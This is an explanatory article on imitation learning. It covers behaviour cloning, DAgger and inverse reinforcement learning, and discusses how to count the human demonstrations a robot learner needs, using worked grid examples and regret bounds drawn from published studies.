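# Measuring how many human demonstrations an AI learner needs

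## Learning from demonstrations: the basic terms

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a family of methods for training a machine by showing it what to do. A person performs the task, a computer records each situation and what the person did in it, and an algorithm turns the record into a rule the machine can follow on its own. This is useful because people can do many things they could not program. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a survey of the field, expect robots in factories and elder care to learn from people who know the work but have no special knowledge of robotics. The learner can also be software. The same survey mentions web sites and computer games, and AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, started from a network trained on human play.

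Giving demonstrations takes time, so the person giving them would like to know when to stop. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) ask how many demonstrations a robot needs to learn to put dishes away, and whether it can determine for itself that it has had enough. The answer depends on what counts as a demonstration. Someone who puts away one rack of dishes has given one demonstration, or several hundred if every recorded instant of the arm's movement counts separately. Researchers use the word both ways. Trinh and colleagues formally define a demonstration as one action in one state, while other authors mean a whole run of the task.

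### A robot on a grid

A robot on a five-by-five grid of squares has to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Mud covers the centre square.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, as the learner represents it. On the grid, the state is the square the robot stands on, so there are 25 states. On a real machine, the designer chooses the representation. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Pomerleau's ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. ALVINN received the road as a picture of 30 by 32 pixels, and anything the picture left out was not part of the state. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. On the grid, the actions are moving one square up, down, left or right. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. One could draw a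 policy for the grid as 25 arrows, one in each square.

The *expert* is the person whose behaviour the robot is to match, though in simulated experiments it is often another program. Here the expert steers the robot four squares along the bottom row to the right-hand wall, then four squares up to the goal. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the run to its end. In this run it consists of eight squares, with the move made in each, and then the goal. The *horizon*, H, is the number of steps in one run, here 8. Some authors set no fixed end and instead multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that distant steps count for less.

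A *reward* is a number assigned to each step. If the robot loses 1 point for entering a dry square, loses 10 for entering a muddy one, and gains 10 for reaching the goal, the expert's route through seven dry squares to the goal scores 3. An equally short route with one muddy square scores −6. *Regret* is how much less reward the learner's policy earns than the expert's policy or the best one, so a robot that takes the muddy route has a regret of 9.

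Policies and floors can both be random, so the exact definition uses averages. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the value of a policy π as

J(π) = E[ r₁(s₁, a₁) + r₂(s₂, a₂) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ],

the expected sum of rewards over one run, where s and a are the state and action at each step. They measure the learner by J(expert) − J(learner). Trinh and colleagues compare with the best possible policy instead. On this grid the two comparisons agree, because no route beats the expert's. With a clumsy expert they come apart: a perfect copy has no regret against the expert and may have plenty against the best policy.

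The learner never observes the reward. The person knows that mud is bad, but the record contains only their moves, so the robot cannot add up its own score and stop training when the score is good enough. Trinh and colleagues therefore define *demonstration sufficiency* as having enough demonstrations for the robot to be confident, to a stated degree, that its regret is below a stated limit.

### Behaviour cloning, and why the copy drifts

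The simplest way to use the record is *behaviour cloning*. The person completes some runs in advance. The computer cuts the trajectories into pairs, each a state and the action the person took there, and pools the pairs. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy until its choices in the recorded states agree with the person's as closely as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits known answers to known inputs. For a policy that gives probabilities, the usual quantity to minimise is

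L(π) = −E[ log π(a | s) ],

averaged over the recorded pairs, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) set out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to what the person did. Once it stops falling, training ends and the policy runs without the person.

On the grid, one run by the expert determines the arrows in eight squares, and the goal needs no arrow. The record contains no information about the other 16 squares, so the algorithm may leave their arrows pointing in any direction.

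The robot has no trouble while it stays on the eight squares. But suppose the fit is imperfect and the policy gets one square wrong, moving up instead of right in the third square of the bottom row. The robot now stands directly below the mud, in a square the expert never entered. If the arrow there points up, the robot drives into the mud. If it points down, the robot returns to the square where it went wrong, moves up again, and repeats this until its eight steps run out, scoring −8 without reaching the goal.

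Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to supervised learning's assumption that the examples a program meets in use come from the same source as its training examples. This assumption fails for a policy because its mistakes affect which states it meets next, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Researchers call the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's own *covariate shift*, and the way one error leads to others *compounding error*.

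Long tasks suffer most from errors. A policy that errs in one step out of twenty has about a one in three chance of making at least one error in eight steps, and is almost certain to make one in a hundred. Rajaraman and colleagues sketch a pessimistic case in which a robot that first errs at step t never recovers, so it forfeits all H − t + 1 remaining steps, including step t. With a longer horizon, it has more steps left to lose. The sketch is pessimistic because many real errors are recoverable. A robot one square off course on dry floor can often still reach the goal if its policy has a sensible arrow there.

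Many current robot policies output several actions at a time. Engineers often argue that this reduces compounding error, because a policy that makes fewer decisions in a run has fewer chances to make mistakes that build on one another. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this argument and tests whether it is the main reason the practice helps.

Pomerleau had encountered this problem with ALVINN. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so a record of competent driving has no examples of how to get back there. He solved this without taking more of the driver's time. Software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were elsewhere on the road, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to match each one. One human action therefore produced 15 training examples. This method only works when the right action for each altered image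 can be calculated, as it can from road geometry but not for handling a crumpled shirt.

### DAgger: labels for the states the learner reaches

When no such formula exists, someone has to supply the missing actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed an algorithm for this, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It has become the standard form of *interactive imitation learning*, in which the expert also supplies actions for states the learner itself reaches. The simplest version of the loop works as follows.

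1. The expert completes some runs, and the algorithm trains a first policy on them, exactly as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner runs that policy and records every state it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those states, which makes them *labelled states*.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
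5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the policy that does best in a final check is the one to keep.

On the grid, the robot strays to the square below the mud. The person is asked which way to move from there and answers "right", so the next policy has a right arrow in that square. If the robot then strays to a different square, the next round covers that one too. With each round, the collected examples cover more of the states that the learner is likely to meet when it acts for itself.

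Ross and colleagues also allow a mixed version. In round i the expert's choice controls the robot with probability βᵢ and the learner's with probability 1 − βᵢ, and β shrinks from round to round. Early policies are poor, and left alone they may wander into states that a better policy would never visit, so labels there are wasted effort. (The "no-regret" of the paper's title is a term from online learning. It compares the learner's average loss over the rounds with that of the best single policy in hindsight, which is a different quantity from the regret defined above.)

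In behaviour cloning the person does the task, but in the simple version of DAgger the robot does it after the first round, at first badly. The person then says what the robot should have done, without seeing those corrections carried out. Gao and colleagues note that labelling every state takes substantial effort from the expert. In some variants, the robot asks for help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky. In others, the person takes over when they see trouble. Such a period of human control is called an *intervention*, and each change of control itself adds to the person's work.

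The person must also be available during training, whereas a recording can be used at any time. Rajaraman and colleagues define a setting for each case. In their no-interaction setting, the learner receives N recorded trajectories and cannot try anything out. In their active setting, it starts with no recordings but can question the expert during N runs of its own. They also study a learner that is given the recordings and exact information about where every action leads, roughly like a robot with a perfect simulator.

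### Inverse reinforcement learning

Both methods so far copy the expert's actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the purpose behind them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to learn tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how speed should trade off against a driver's other concerns. The learner assumes that the expert is maximising an unknown reward, which is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as whether it is dry floor, mud or the goal. It searches for weights that would explain the expert's behaviour, then plans a route that scores well under them. If the expert repeatedly goes round the mud, the learner can infer a heavy penalty for mud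 and plan a way round it from any square on the grid, including squares that no demonstration visited.

The inference is never certain, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since it makes every route equally good. On the grid, an expert who hates mud would produce the single run along the bottom row and up the wall, but an expert with no view about mud might produce it too. Bayesian versions of the method deal with this by giving each candidate reward a probability and revising it as demonstrations arrive. Trinh and colleagues build on such a version because the robot can use the spread of rewards that are still plausible to estimate how wrong its policy could be.

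### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Authors often call a learning method sample-efficient, meaning that it needs few samples, but they count different things as samples. In reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error on a reward it can observe, a sample is usually one step in the environment, in which the learner acts and sees what happens. In imitation learning, a sample may instead be a piece of human input. A method can need few samples of one kind and many of the other.

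Behaviour cloning takes no steps in the environment during training, but Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, observe that it tends to succeed only with large amounts of expert data. Their own method, GAIL, trains a second network to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make the two harder to tell apart. GAIL can reuse a small set of expert trajectories throughout training, but every adjustment requires new runs by the learner. Ho and Ermon describe it as efficient with expert data but not particularly efficient with environment interaction. They explain that GAIL needs less from the expert because it explores at random to find the actions that bring it closer to the expert's behaviour, whereas DAgger can ask the expert which actions to take.

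Whether a method should save demonstrations or environment steps depends on which are harder to obtain. In a simulator, environment steps take computing time, and *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) focuses on reducing them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assumes that the environment is easy to rearrange and the expert's time is scarce, and examines in which versions of the environment the expert should demonstrate. Gao and colleagues point out that attempts on a physical robot use up time and equipment and often need a person to supervise or to put things back in place, so a method that needs few demonstrations but many trial runs may still take up a lot of someone's time.

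Trinh and colleagues use sample efficiency in the human sense: how little a person must provide before the robot performs well. *Human burden* is broader and takes in all that the training costs that person, including time, attention and interruptions. Researchers count human input in several units:

- unique states, meaning the different states in which the person has supplied an action, each counted once
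- labelled states, each one an answer from the person about the right action in that state
- trajectories, or whole runs from start to end
- interventions, and the changes of control that come with them
- hours of the person's time
- money

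## What gets counted: unique states, labelled states and trajectories

Trinh and colleagues count demonstrations differently depending on the environment. In a discrete environment, which has a finite list of separate states, like the squares of a grid, they count the unique states in which the human has supplied an action. In a continuous environment, where a position or speed can take any value in a range, they count demonstrated trajectories. Their reason for both counts is that an accurate method can still be impractical if the person has to give too many demonstrations before the robot performs well. They call this demand on the person "human interaction burden".

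Each unit matches how they simulate a teacher. In their discrete environments, a grid and a driving game, a program picks a random state and supplies the best action there. In the continuous ones, a moon lander and a robot that must avoid lava, it picks a random starting state and supplies a whole run from it. The count therefore rises by one with each demonstration, as long as no state comes up twice.

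### Three runs on the grid

This example uses the five-by-five grid again, with dry floor everywhere. Each square's coordinates are its column and row, so the bottom left corner is (1,1) and the goal is (5,5). The expert always goes right to the wall and then up, and gives three runs.

| Run starts at | Labelled states | New states |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 8 | 8 |
| (3,1) | 6 | 0 |
| (1,3) | 6 | 4 |
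| All three runs | 20 | 12 |

The run from (3,1) starts partway along the run from (1,1) and follows it to the goal. It adds a trajectory and six labelled states, but no new state. The run from (1,3) crosses four new squares and joins the first route at (5,3). Of the 24 squares other than the goal, 12 now have a label. The robot has therefore had 3 demonstrations if we count trajectories, 20 if we count labelled states and 12 if we count unique states.

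If the expert had started from (1,3), (1,4) and (1,5) instead, there would again be three trajectories, with 15 labelled states, 14 of them unique. This set would have more unique states than the earlier one, even though the person would have made five fewer moves. The number of unique states is therefore a better measure of how much of the grid the robot has been shown than of the person's burden.

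The teacher can also give more answers than there are different states labelled when a program or a robot picks the states. If it picks at random among 24 squares, with repeats allowed, the teacher answers about 16 times on average before 12 different squares have a label, and about 91 times before all 24 do.

### When a repeated state is worth something

If the expert always makes the same move in the same square and the learner only copies, the second visit to (3,1) added nothing, because the learner already had the arrow for that square. Trinh and colleagues similarly call a demonstration redundant if the robot has seen it before, and say it gives no new information.

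People are less consistent than that. When Trinh and colleagues asked volunteers to teach the grid task, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal. Suppose a person errs that often and each error is independent of the last. With one label for a square, the learner has a 14% chance of a wrong arrow. With three labels, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 5%. The extra labels have made the policy more reliable, and the count of unique states still stands at one. (If the person has misunderstood the task, they will repeat the same mistake, and asking again won't help.)

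Repeats can even matter to the learner that Trinh and colleagues use. It assumes that the expert tends to choose better actions but sometimes slips, and it multiplies together the probabilities of all the recorded pairs:

P(D | R) = ∏ P(a | s, R), where P(a | s, R) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

D is the record and R is a candidate reward. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. Suppose two candidate rewards start out equally plausible, and the expert moves right at (3,1) with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Seeing "right" once raises the first candidate's probability to 64%, seeing it twice raises it to 76%, and seeing it three times raises it to 85%. Repeats therefore inform this learner, provided the record keeps duplicates. They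 stop doing so only if β is so large that the expert always picks the best action, and no two actions are equally good.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, separated the number of states from the quality of the labels in an experiment with scripted experts. The experts performed two simulated tasks, steering a point past an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. In one version random noise disturbed the robot's motion, and in the other it disturbed the expert's actions, with the noise matched so that both versions covered the same spread of states. Learners did only moderately worse with the noisy actions when they had 1,000 runs of the first task or 200 of the second, but substantially worse when they had 10 or 50 runs, because a few noisy examples were not enough to work out what the expert normally does.

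### Why unique states fail in continuous spaces

On a physical robot, nearly every recorded instant is a new state, because joint angles differ in some decimal place and no two camera images match. The number of unique states therefore rises with the recording rate, which is a software setting.

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, recorded a person steering a small robot arm to put a ball in a basket. Runs lasted 17 seconds on average. Cowling used 30 frames a second, which gives about 510 states for an average run. At 10 frames a second, the same work by the person would give about 170. *RoboJEPA* (2026) pools robot datasets recorded at 1 to 60 frames a second. At those rates, Cowling's average run would give between 17 and 1,020 states.

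There is some evidence that the extra states contain little new information. *FAST* (2025) compresses short sequences of robot actions into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. It needs roughly 30 tokens per sequence for each arm, largely regardless of how often the robot recorded its actions. A tutorial, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), says that sampling a path more often may not improve the dataset unless the path spreads over the space the robot needs to know.

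Removing states can help. Cowling's recordings began with a pause before the operator moved, and one of the four policies tested, Diffusion Policy, almost never started moving after training on them. Cutting the pause removed 17.4% of all frames and fixed the problem. In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) chose which instants to keep throughout each run. Their method spaces the kept points by how far the arm moves and how sharply it speeds up, slows down or turns, so it removes almost all of a pause but preserves the detail of the slowing before a grasp. It kept between 28% and 40% of the points, depending on the task. Compared with the usual practice of keeping every third frame, it raised average success over three tasks from 47.8% to 71.8% with one policy and from 62.7% to 80.2% with another.

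Success depended heavily on which points Yang and colleagues dropped. When they gave less weight to acceleration, the share of points kept fell from about 28% to 20%. Success at covering a cube with a cup barely changed, from 72.2% to 69.4%, but success at stacking one cube on another fell from 72.2% to 45.8%, because the discarded points included those from the careful slowdown before contact.

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced the counting problem earlier, when they wanted to reward an agent for visiting states it had rarely seen. Counting visits is easy when there are few states. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that in a world much bigger than the agent, the agent may never return to the same state. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) found that visit counts were almost always zero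 in practice and proposed a *pseudo-count*, which uses a model of how likely each state is, so that earlier visits to similar states count partly towards a state's total.

A cruder solution is to sort states into bins. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) describes projecting the state onto k random directions and keeping only the sign of each result. Two states with the same k signs count as one. There are at most 2ᵏ bins, so k = 10 allows 1,024 different states and k = 20 allows about a million. One could count the bins that a person's demonstrations occupy, but the total would depend on k, much as the raw count depends on the frame rate.

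### What a trajectory count leaves out

The number of trajectories does not change with the recording rate, and anyone watching can count them. But trajectories differ in length and in how much effort they take to demonstrate. A demonstration of only the steps a robot lacks would count as one trajectory, as would a demonstration of the full task, but in *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (2023) the shorter kind took people 61% less time on average.

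Trajectories are also unequal in value. Belkhale and colleagues compared sets of 100 human runs of one simulated task, moving a can. The policy trained on the better operators' runs, which were about 140 steps long, succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 22% for the policy trained on the worst operators' runs, which were about 300 steps long. Both sets had the same number of trajectories, but the worst operators' set had about twice as many labelled states.

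Robots can learn better from some successful demonstrations than from others, although that comparison may show only that unskilled operators are bad at the task. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) fixed the number of demonstrations at 30 and used only those that completed the task. In simulation, robots learned well when all 30 were alike in path, grip and timing. When one of these varied between demonstrations, the robots' success rate fell by 70 percentage points on average. The researchers then trained ten novices with visual guides in a headset, while ten others practised without them. Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without guides. On block tasks, the success rate was 63 percentage points higher for robots that learned from the trained group.

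The figure of 30 also leaves out the human time spent on 90 practice runs that each participant did between the first and last tests. The practice may well be worth that time, since the trained group still taught better two months later. *Obstacles and Opportunities for Learning from Demonstration in Practical Industrial Assembly* (2023), a review of industrial uses, treats the number of demonstrations as an important sign of whether a method is usable, but found twelve studies that gave no number or wrote only "several" or "a few".

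### Shares of states, and why the counts don't convert

Trinh and colleagues report their discrete results as a share of all the states, so the figure depends on how many states there are. The three runs in the table above cover 50% of the grid. If that grid were the corner of a ten-by-ten room with the same goal, the same runs would cover 12%. If the grid stayed the same size but the state also recorded whether the robot was carrying a parcel, the number of states would double and the share would fall to 25%. The person would have done the same work in each case. A share can be useful for comparing two methods on the same grid, but it is a poor measure of labour unless the number of states is reported with it.

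The discrete and continuous results also can't be compared directly. In one experiment, Trinh and colleagues' robot needed 67% of the states in the discrete environments and 6.12 demonstrations in the continuous ones. (The paper labels the 6.12 as "states" too, though by its own rule these are trajectories.) We can't tell which kind of environment required more work from the teacher without knowing how long the demonstrations were and how much they overlapped. On the grid, six demonstrations from the bottom left corner cover 8 squares, while five demonstrations, one from the left end of each row, cover all 24.

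### Coverage and undemonstrated states

A possible compromise is to measure *coverage*, meaning how much of what the robot will encounter is similar to something in its recorded data. Exact matches are then unnecessary, and a second recording of nearly the same situation adds little.

Belkhale and colleagues define coverage as the probability that the learner's next state falls within a tolerance ε of at least one of N recorded next states. They work out the case in which the learner acts just as the expert does and only random noise in the motion separates them:

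coverage = 1 − (1 − erf(ε / 2σ)ᵈ)ᴺ.

σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of dimensions of the state, and erf is the error function, which gives probabilities for normally distributed noise. The term erf(ε / 2σ)ᵈ is the chance that one recorded state is close enough in every dimension, and the full formula gives the chance that at least one of N is. The result is best treated as an upper limit, because the formula assumes the N comparisons are independent although they all involve the same new state. With a tolerance equal to the noise, five recorded states give up to 97% coverage in one dimension. In six dimensions, such as six joint positions, five give about 10%, and even a hundred give 87%. Coverage is therefore practical for an arm only with a generous tolerance, and how generous it can be depends on how well the learner handles unseen states.

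A measure of coverage can guide demonstrators as they record. In *EgoGuide*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) gave demonstrators a handheld gripper and a headset. Before each recording, the system compared the current camera views and hand position with the most similar ones already stored, and displayed scores from 0 to 100 for how new they were. The demonstrator could then move the objects, start from a different angle, or begin in the middle of the task. When sorting peppers into trays, robots reached 50% success with 200 guided demonstrations or 400 unguided ones. On a harder task, putting garlic in a drawer, the robot succeeded in half of its 20 trials after training on 400 guided demonstrations and in none after training on 400 unguided ones, even though the guided set had about a quarter fewer frames. Guidance added 4.3 seconds per demonstration, and volunteers found the headset tiring.

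All of this measures how close the record is to a state, while the user cares whether the robot can do the job there. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, build their measure on the job itself. Let B be the set of situations the robot should handle, R the set it handles after training, and b the set the person demonstrated. The *undemonstrated states* are

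B \ (R ∪ b),

the situations in B that the person did not demonstrate and the robot still cannot handle. The name is slightly misleading, since a situation nobody demonstrated drops out of the set once the robot copes with it. Take the three runs on the grid, with B as the 24 possible starting squares. A learner that only stores arrows has 12 undemonstrated states. One that has worked out the rule "right to the wall, then up" has none.

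This version also works in continuous spaces, if someone chooses test points. In their first experiment, Sena and Howard had people guide a small robot arm through a maze from anywhere in a start zone of 20 by 6 centimetres. They laid 140 points over the zone and checked whether the robot could plan a good path from each one. As the grid gets finer, the share of points the robot handles should stabilise, whereas a raw count of states keeps rising.

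Their second experiment took place at a plant nursery. Thirty-six people with no background in robotics taught a robot arm to lift plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin, by guiding the arm by hand. Each person taught the task three times from scratch, for up to 15 minutes, and gave as many demonstrations as they liked. A "state" in this study is one plant position, and a demonstration is a whole run. The four groups of nine differed in which of the robot's attempts they saw while teaching. One group saw none until the end of the session, and another saw the robot repeat the demonstration it had just received. A third saw it try the same five plants, at the four corners and the centre of the tray, after every demonstration. The last group chose when to test it and on which plant.

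Sena and Howard also counted *ambiguous demonstrations*, which hardly change the robot's performance, usually because they resemble earlier ones. They scored each teacher's *efficiency* as the share of plants the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations. They want few demonstrations because more of them generally means more teaching time and storage space.

| What the teacher saw | Undemonstrated states | Ambiguous demonstrations | Wrong plant demonstrated | Mean efficiency |
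|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 499 | 54 | 4 | 12.8% |
| Repeat of the last demonstration | 619 | 51 | 0 | 13.9% |
| Five fixed test plants | 827 | 6 | 3 | 23.5% |
| Tests chosen by the teacher | 485 | 39 | 3 | 15.3% |

The group that saw five test plants was the most efficient by a wide margin and wasted almost no demonstrations, but it also left the most plants that the robot could not pick. Each group had 2,700 plant positions (nine people teaching three times each). This group left about 31% of them undemonstrated, compared with 18% for the group that saw nothing until the end.

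Sena and Howard suggest that these teachers either stopped too soon or ran out of time. The second explanation is plausible because one attempt by the robot took about 25 seconds, so a round of five took about two minutes. A 15-minute session had room for at most seven rounds, even if the demonstrations themselves had taken no time. The number of demonstrations was a poor guide to teaching time here because the teachers spent most of their time watching the robot.

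A teacher can get a higher efficiency score by stopping early. A teacher whose one demonstration lets the robot handle 30 of 100 plants scores 30%, while one who gives ten demonstrations and gets the robot to handle all 100 plants scores 10%. But a nursery that needs the whole tray cleared would want the second teacher.

The number of undemonstrated states comes closest to what such a user wants to know, but someone must first write down B, which is easy for a tray of 100 plants but harder for a kitchen. They must also find out what the robot can do in each case. Sena and Howard were able to use a computer to generate and check the robot's path for every plant. Trying all 100 on the real arm, at 25 seconds each, would have taken about 42 minutes, nearly three times as long as a whole teaching session.

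## Mathematical results when the cost is counted in trajectories

Testing a robot in every situation takes a long time, as with the 100 plants at the nursery, so it would help to know in advance how well a robot will do after a given number of demonstrations. Theorists have proved guarantees about this, most of which count whole runs. These guarantees tend to be pessimistic compared with experience with any one robot, because each must hold for every task that meets its assumptions, including the hardest.

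### From unseen states to regret

Rajaraman and colleagues study tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a fixed horizon of H steps. Each step earns between 0 and 1 point, so a run can score at most H. The expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The expert completes N runs, and the learner copies the expert's action wherever those runs show one and acts arbitrarily elsewhere. Because the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps, the learner treats "state 7 at step 3" and "state 7 at step 4" as separate cases.

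The argument has three steps.

1. The learner can only go wrong at step t in a state that none of the N runs reached at step t. Everywhere else it has the expert's action and copies it.

2. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step t with probability p. All N runs miss that state with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that they miss it and a new run then lands in it is p(1 − p)ᴺ. This is largest when p = 1/(N + 1), and it never exceeds 4/(9N). Adding up over all the states gives at most 4|S|/(9N).

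3. An error can cost every remaining point in the run. Ross and Bagnell had already shown that a learner with an average error rate of ε on the expert's states has a regret of at most H²ε. One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first error could happen, and the other from the number of points it could then lose.

Putting 4|S|/(9N) in place of ε gives

regret ≤ (4/9) · |S|H² / N,

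or, without the constant, a regret of order |S|H²/N.

The second step explains that, with 1,000 recorded runs, the states that cause the most trouble are those that come up about once in a thousand runs. They are often missing from the record but still common enough to matter. A state that comes up in one run out of ten is almost certainly in the record. A state that comes up once in a million runs is probably missing, but the robot will hardly ever meet it.

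With 50 states, a horizon of 10 and 1,000 trajectories, the formula gives 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5, half of the maximum score. With 10,000 trajectories it gives 0.5. These figures leave out the constant, which would lower them to 2.2 and 0.22. Theorists usually drop constants because they care more about how the bound scales. Ten times as many trajectories cut it to a tenth, and doubling the horizon quadruples it.

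The bound is an average over all the recordings the expert might have made, but a real teacher has only one set. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove a version that holds for a single set with probability 1 − δ, with an extra term of order √|S| · H² log(H/δ)/N. They also cover an expert who varies its actions at random. The learner then copies the frequencies it has seen, and the average bound grows only by a factor of log N.

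This derivation relates the number of trajectories to the number of unique states recorded. The learner is safe in any recorded state. If the same state at different steps is counted separately, the example has at most 50 × 10 = 500 states to record. A thousand runs contain 10,000 labelled states, so at least 9,500 of them are repeats. This happens because the expert can't choose which states come up. A state that it passes through once in a thousand runs will take about a thousand runs to record, and nearly all the labels collected before then will be for states already recorded.

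### Asking the expert during the run

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that the active setting, where the learner questions the expert during N runs of its own, doesn't help in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is a task on which the learner's regret is of order |S|H²/N.

They prove it by building such a task, with one bad state and the rest ordinary. In an ordinary state, the expert's action earns 1 point, and the next state is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. Any other action earns nothing and sends the learner to the bad state, where it stays without earning anything until the run ends. The expert's action for each state and step is chosen at random in advance, so there is no pattern to discover. The distribution gives every ordinary state but one a probability of 1/(N + 1), the most damaging value from the derivation above, and the last ordinary state gets the remaining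 probability.

A learner that ignores the expert's answer enters the bad state and learns nothing more in that run, so it does best by asking at every step and following the answers. Each run then produces exactly the trajectory the expert would have recorded, so N runs with questions give the learner the same information as N recordings.

In the example above, with 1,000 runs and two possible actions, this task has 48 rare states. At each step the learner has a 1.8% chance of meeting a state that is missing from its record, and it then guesses right half the time. Its average regret is about 0.47 points out of 10. Doubling the horizon to 20 raises the regret to about 1.75, nearly four times as much, so regret on this task does grow roughly with H². At the original horizon of 10, however, the regret is only about a fifth of the 2.2 that the upper bound allows.

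Ross and Bagnell's earlier example of quadratic growth was weaker. It involved one particular learner with a given error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would solve the example perfectly after a single trajectory.

The new task puts methods like DAgger at a disadvantage because there is no way back from the bad state for the expert to demonstrate. The result also counts a recorded run the same as a run in which the learner asks the expert questions. Counting each answer separately can reverse the comparison.

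### What a simulator is worth

Knowing exactly where every action leads does improve the bound. Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, splits the recordings in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state and takes each action after leaving those familiar states. Because it knows the transition rules, it can calculate the same frequencies for any candidate policy, and it picks the policy that matches best. It can therefore correct some of its own mistakes without having seen the expert make and correct them.

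Even a learner that knows the rules perfectly can't always work out the expert's action. In some tasks, each run stays in the state where it began, and only the expert's action earns points there. If the record doesn't contain that state, knowing that the robot will stay put doesn't help the learner guess the action. Tasks of this kind give a lower bound of order |S|H/N.

| What the learner has | Order of the regret | 1,000 trajectories | 10,000 trajectories |
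|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | \|S\|H²/N | 5 | 0.5 |
| Answers during N runs of its own | \|S\|H²/N | 5 | 0.5 |
| Recordings and exact transition rules | \|S\|H^1.5/N | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| Lower bound with exact transition rules | \|S\|H/N | 0.5 | 0.05 |

(The figures are for 50 states and a horizon of 10, without constants.)

The exact rules are rarely known for real robots, but a robot can estimate them by practising, without the expert and without seeing any reward. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) collects the known bounds on both expert trajectories and practice runs. In the example with 50 states, with four actions and a target regret of 5% of the maximum score, behaviour cloning needs about 10,000 expert trajectories, again ignoring constants. The algorithm MB-TAIL needs about 3,200, plus some 40 million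 practice runs. That could be worthwhile in a fast simulator, but on a real arm, at ten seconds a run, the practice would take more than twelve years.

Practice can't replace demonstrations entirely. Li and colleagues prove lower bounds on how much of each the learner needs. They explain that the learner can find out where its actions lead by practising, but its only evidence about what the expert is trying to achieve comes from demonstrations.

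### A bound without the square of the horizon

The H² in these results had long been the main theoretical argument for interactive methods. DAgger's guarantee is of order μH log B/N, where B is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among and μ is the most that one wrong action can worsen the outcome if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On dry floor with time to spare, a wrong move sets the grid robot back only a move or two, so μ is small and the guarantee grows with H instead of H².

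Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that recordings alone can do about as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, behaviour cloning achieves

regret ≤ 8R log(2B/δ) / N,

where R is the maximum total reward in a run. This is of order R log B/N. The expert must be deterministic, and its policy must be one of the B candidates. The learner must also minimise the log loss, the standard quantity introduced earlier, instead of counting mismatched actions.

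Their proof depends only on whether a run contains any disagreement. If the learner and the expert start in the same state, they take the same actions until the first step at which they would disagree, so it doesn't matter which of them was in control up to that point. The chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is therefore the same in the learner's runs as in the expert's, and recordings of the expert are enough to make it small. A run loses at most R if it contains a disagreement and nothing otherwise. Minimising the log loss over whole trajectories reduces the chance of a disagreement at a rate of log B/N, however long the runs are.

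H does not appear in the formula, but it can still affect regret through R or B. If the only reward is one point for finishing the task, R is 1 and the horizon has no effect through R. If every step can earn a point, R equals H and regret grows in proportion to the horizon. B depends on whether the policy is the same at every step. With 50 states and four actions, a policy that ignores the step number has 50 entries, and log B is about 69. A policy with separate entries for each of ten steps has 500, and log B is about 693. This second case yields the H² of Rajaraman and colleagues, so the two results don't conflict. Foster and colleagues consider the first kind of policy more relevant because almost all policies trained in practice share their parameters across steps.

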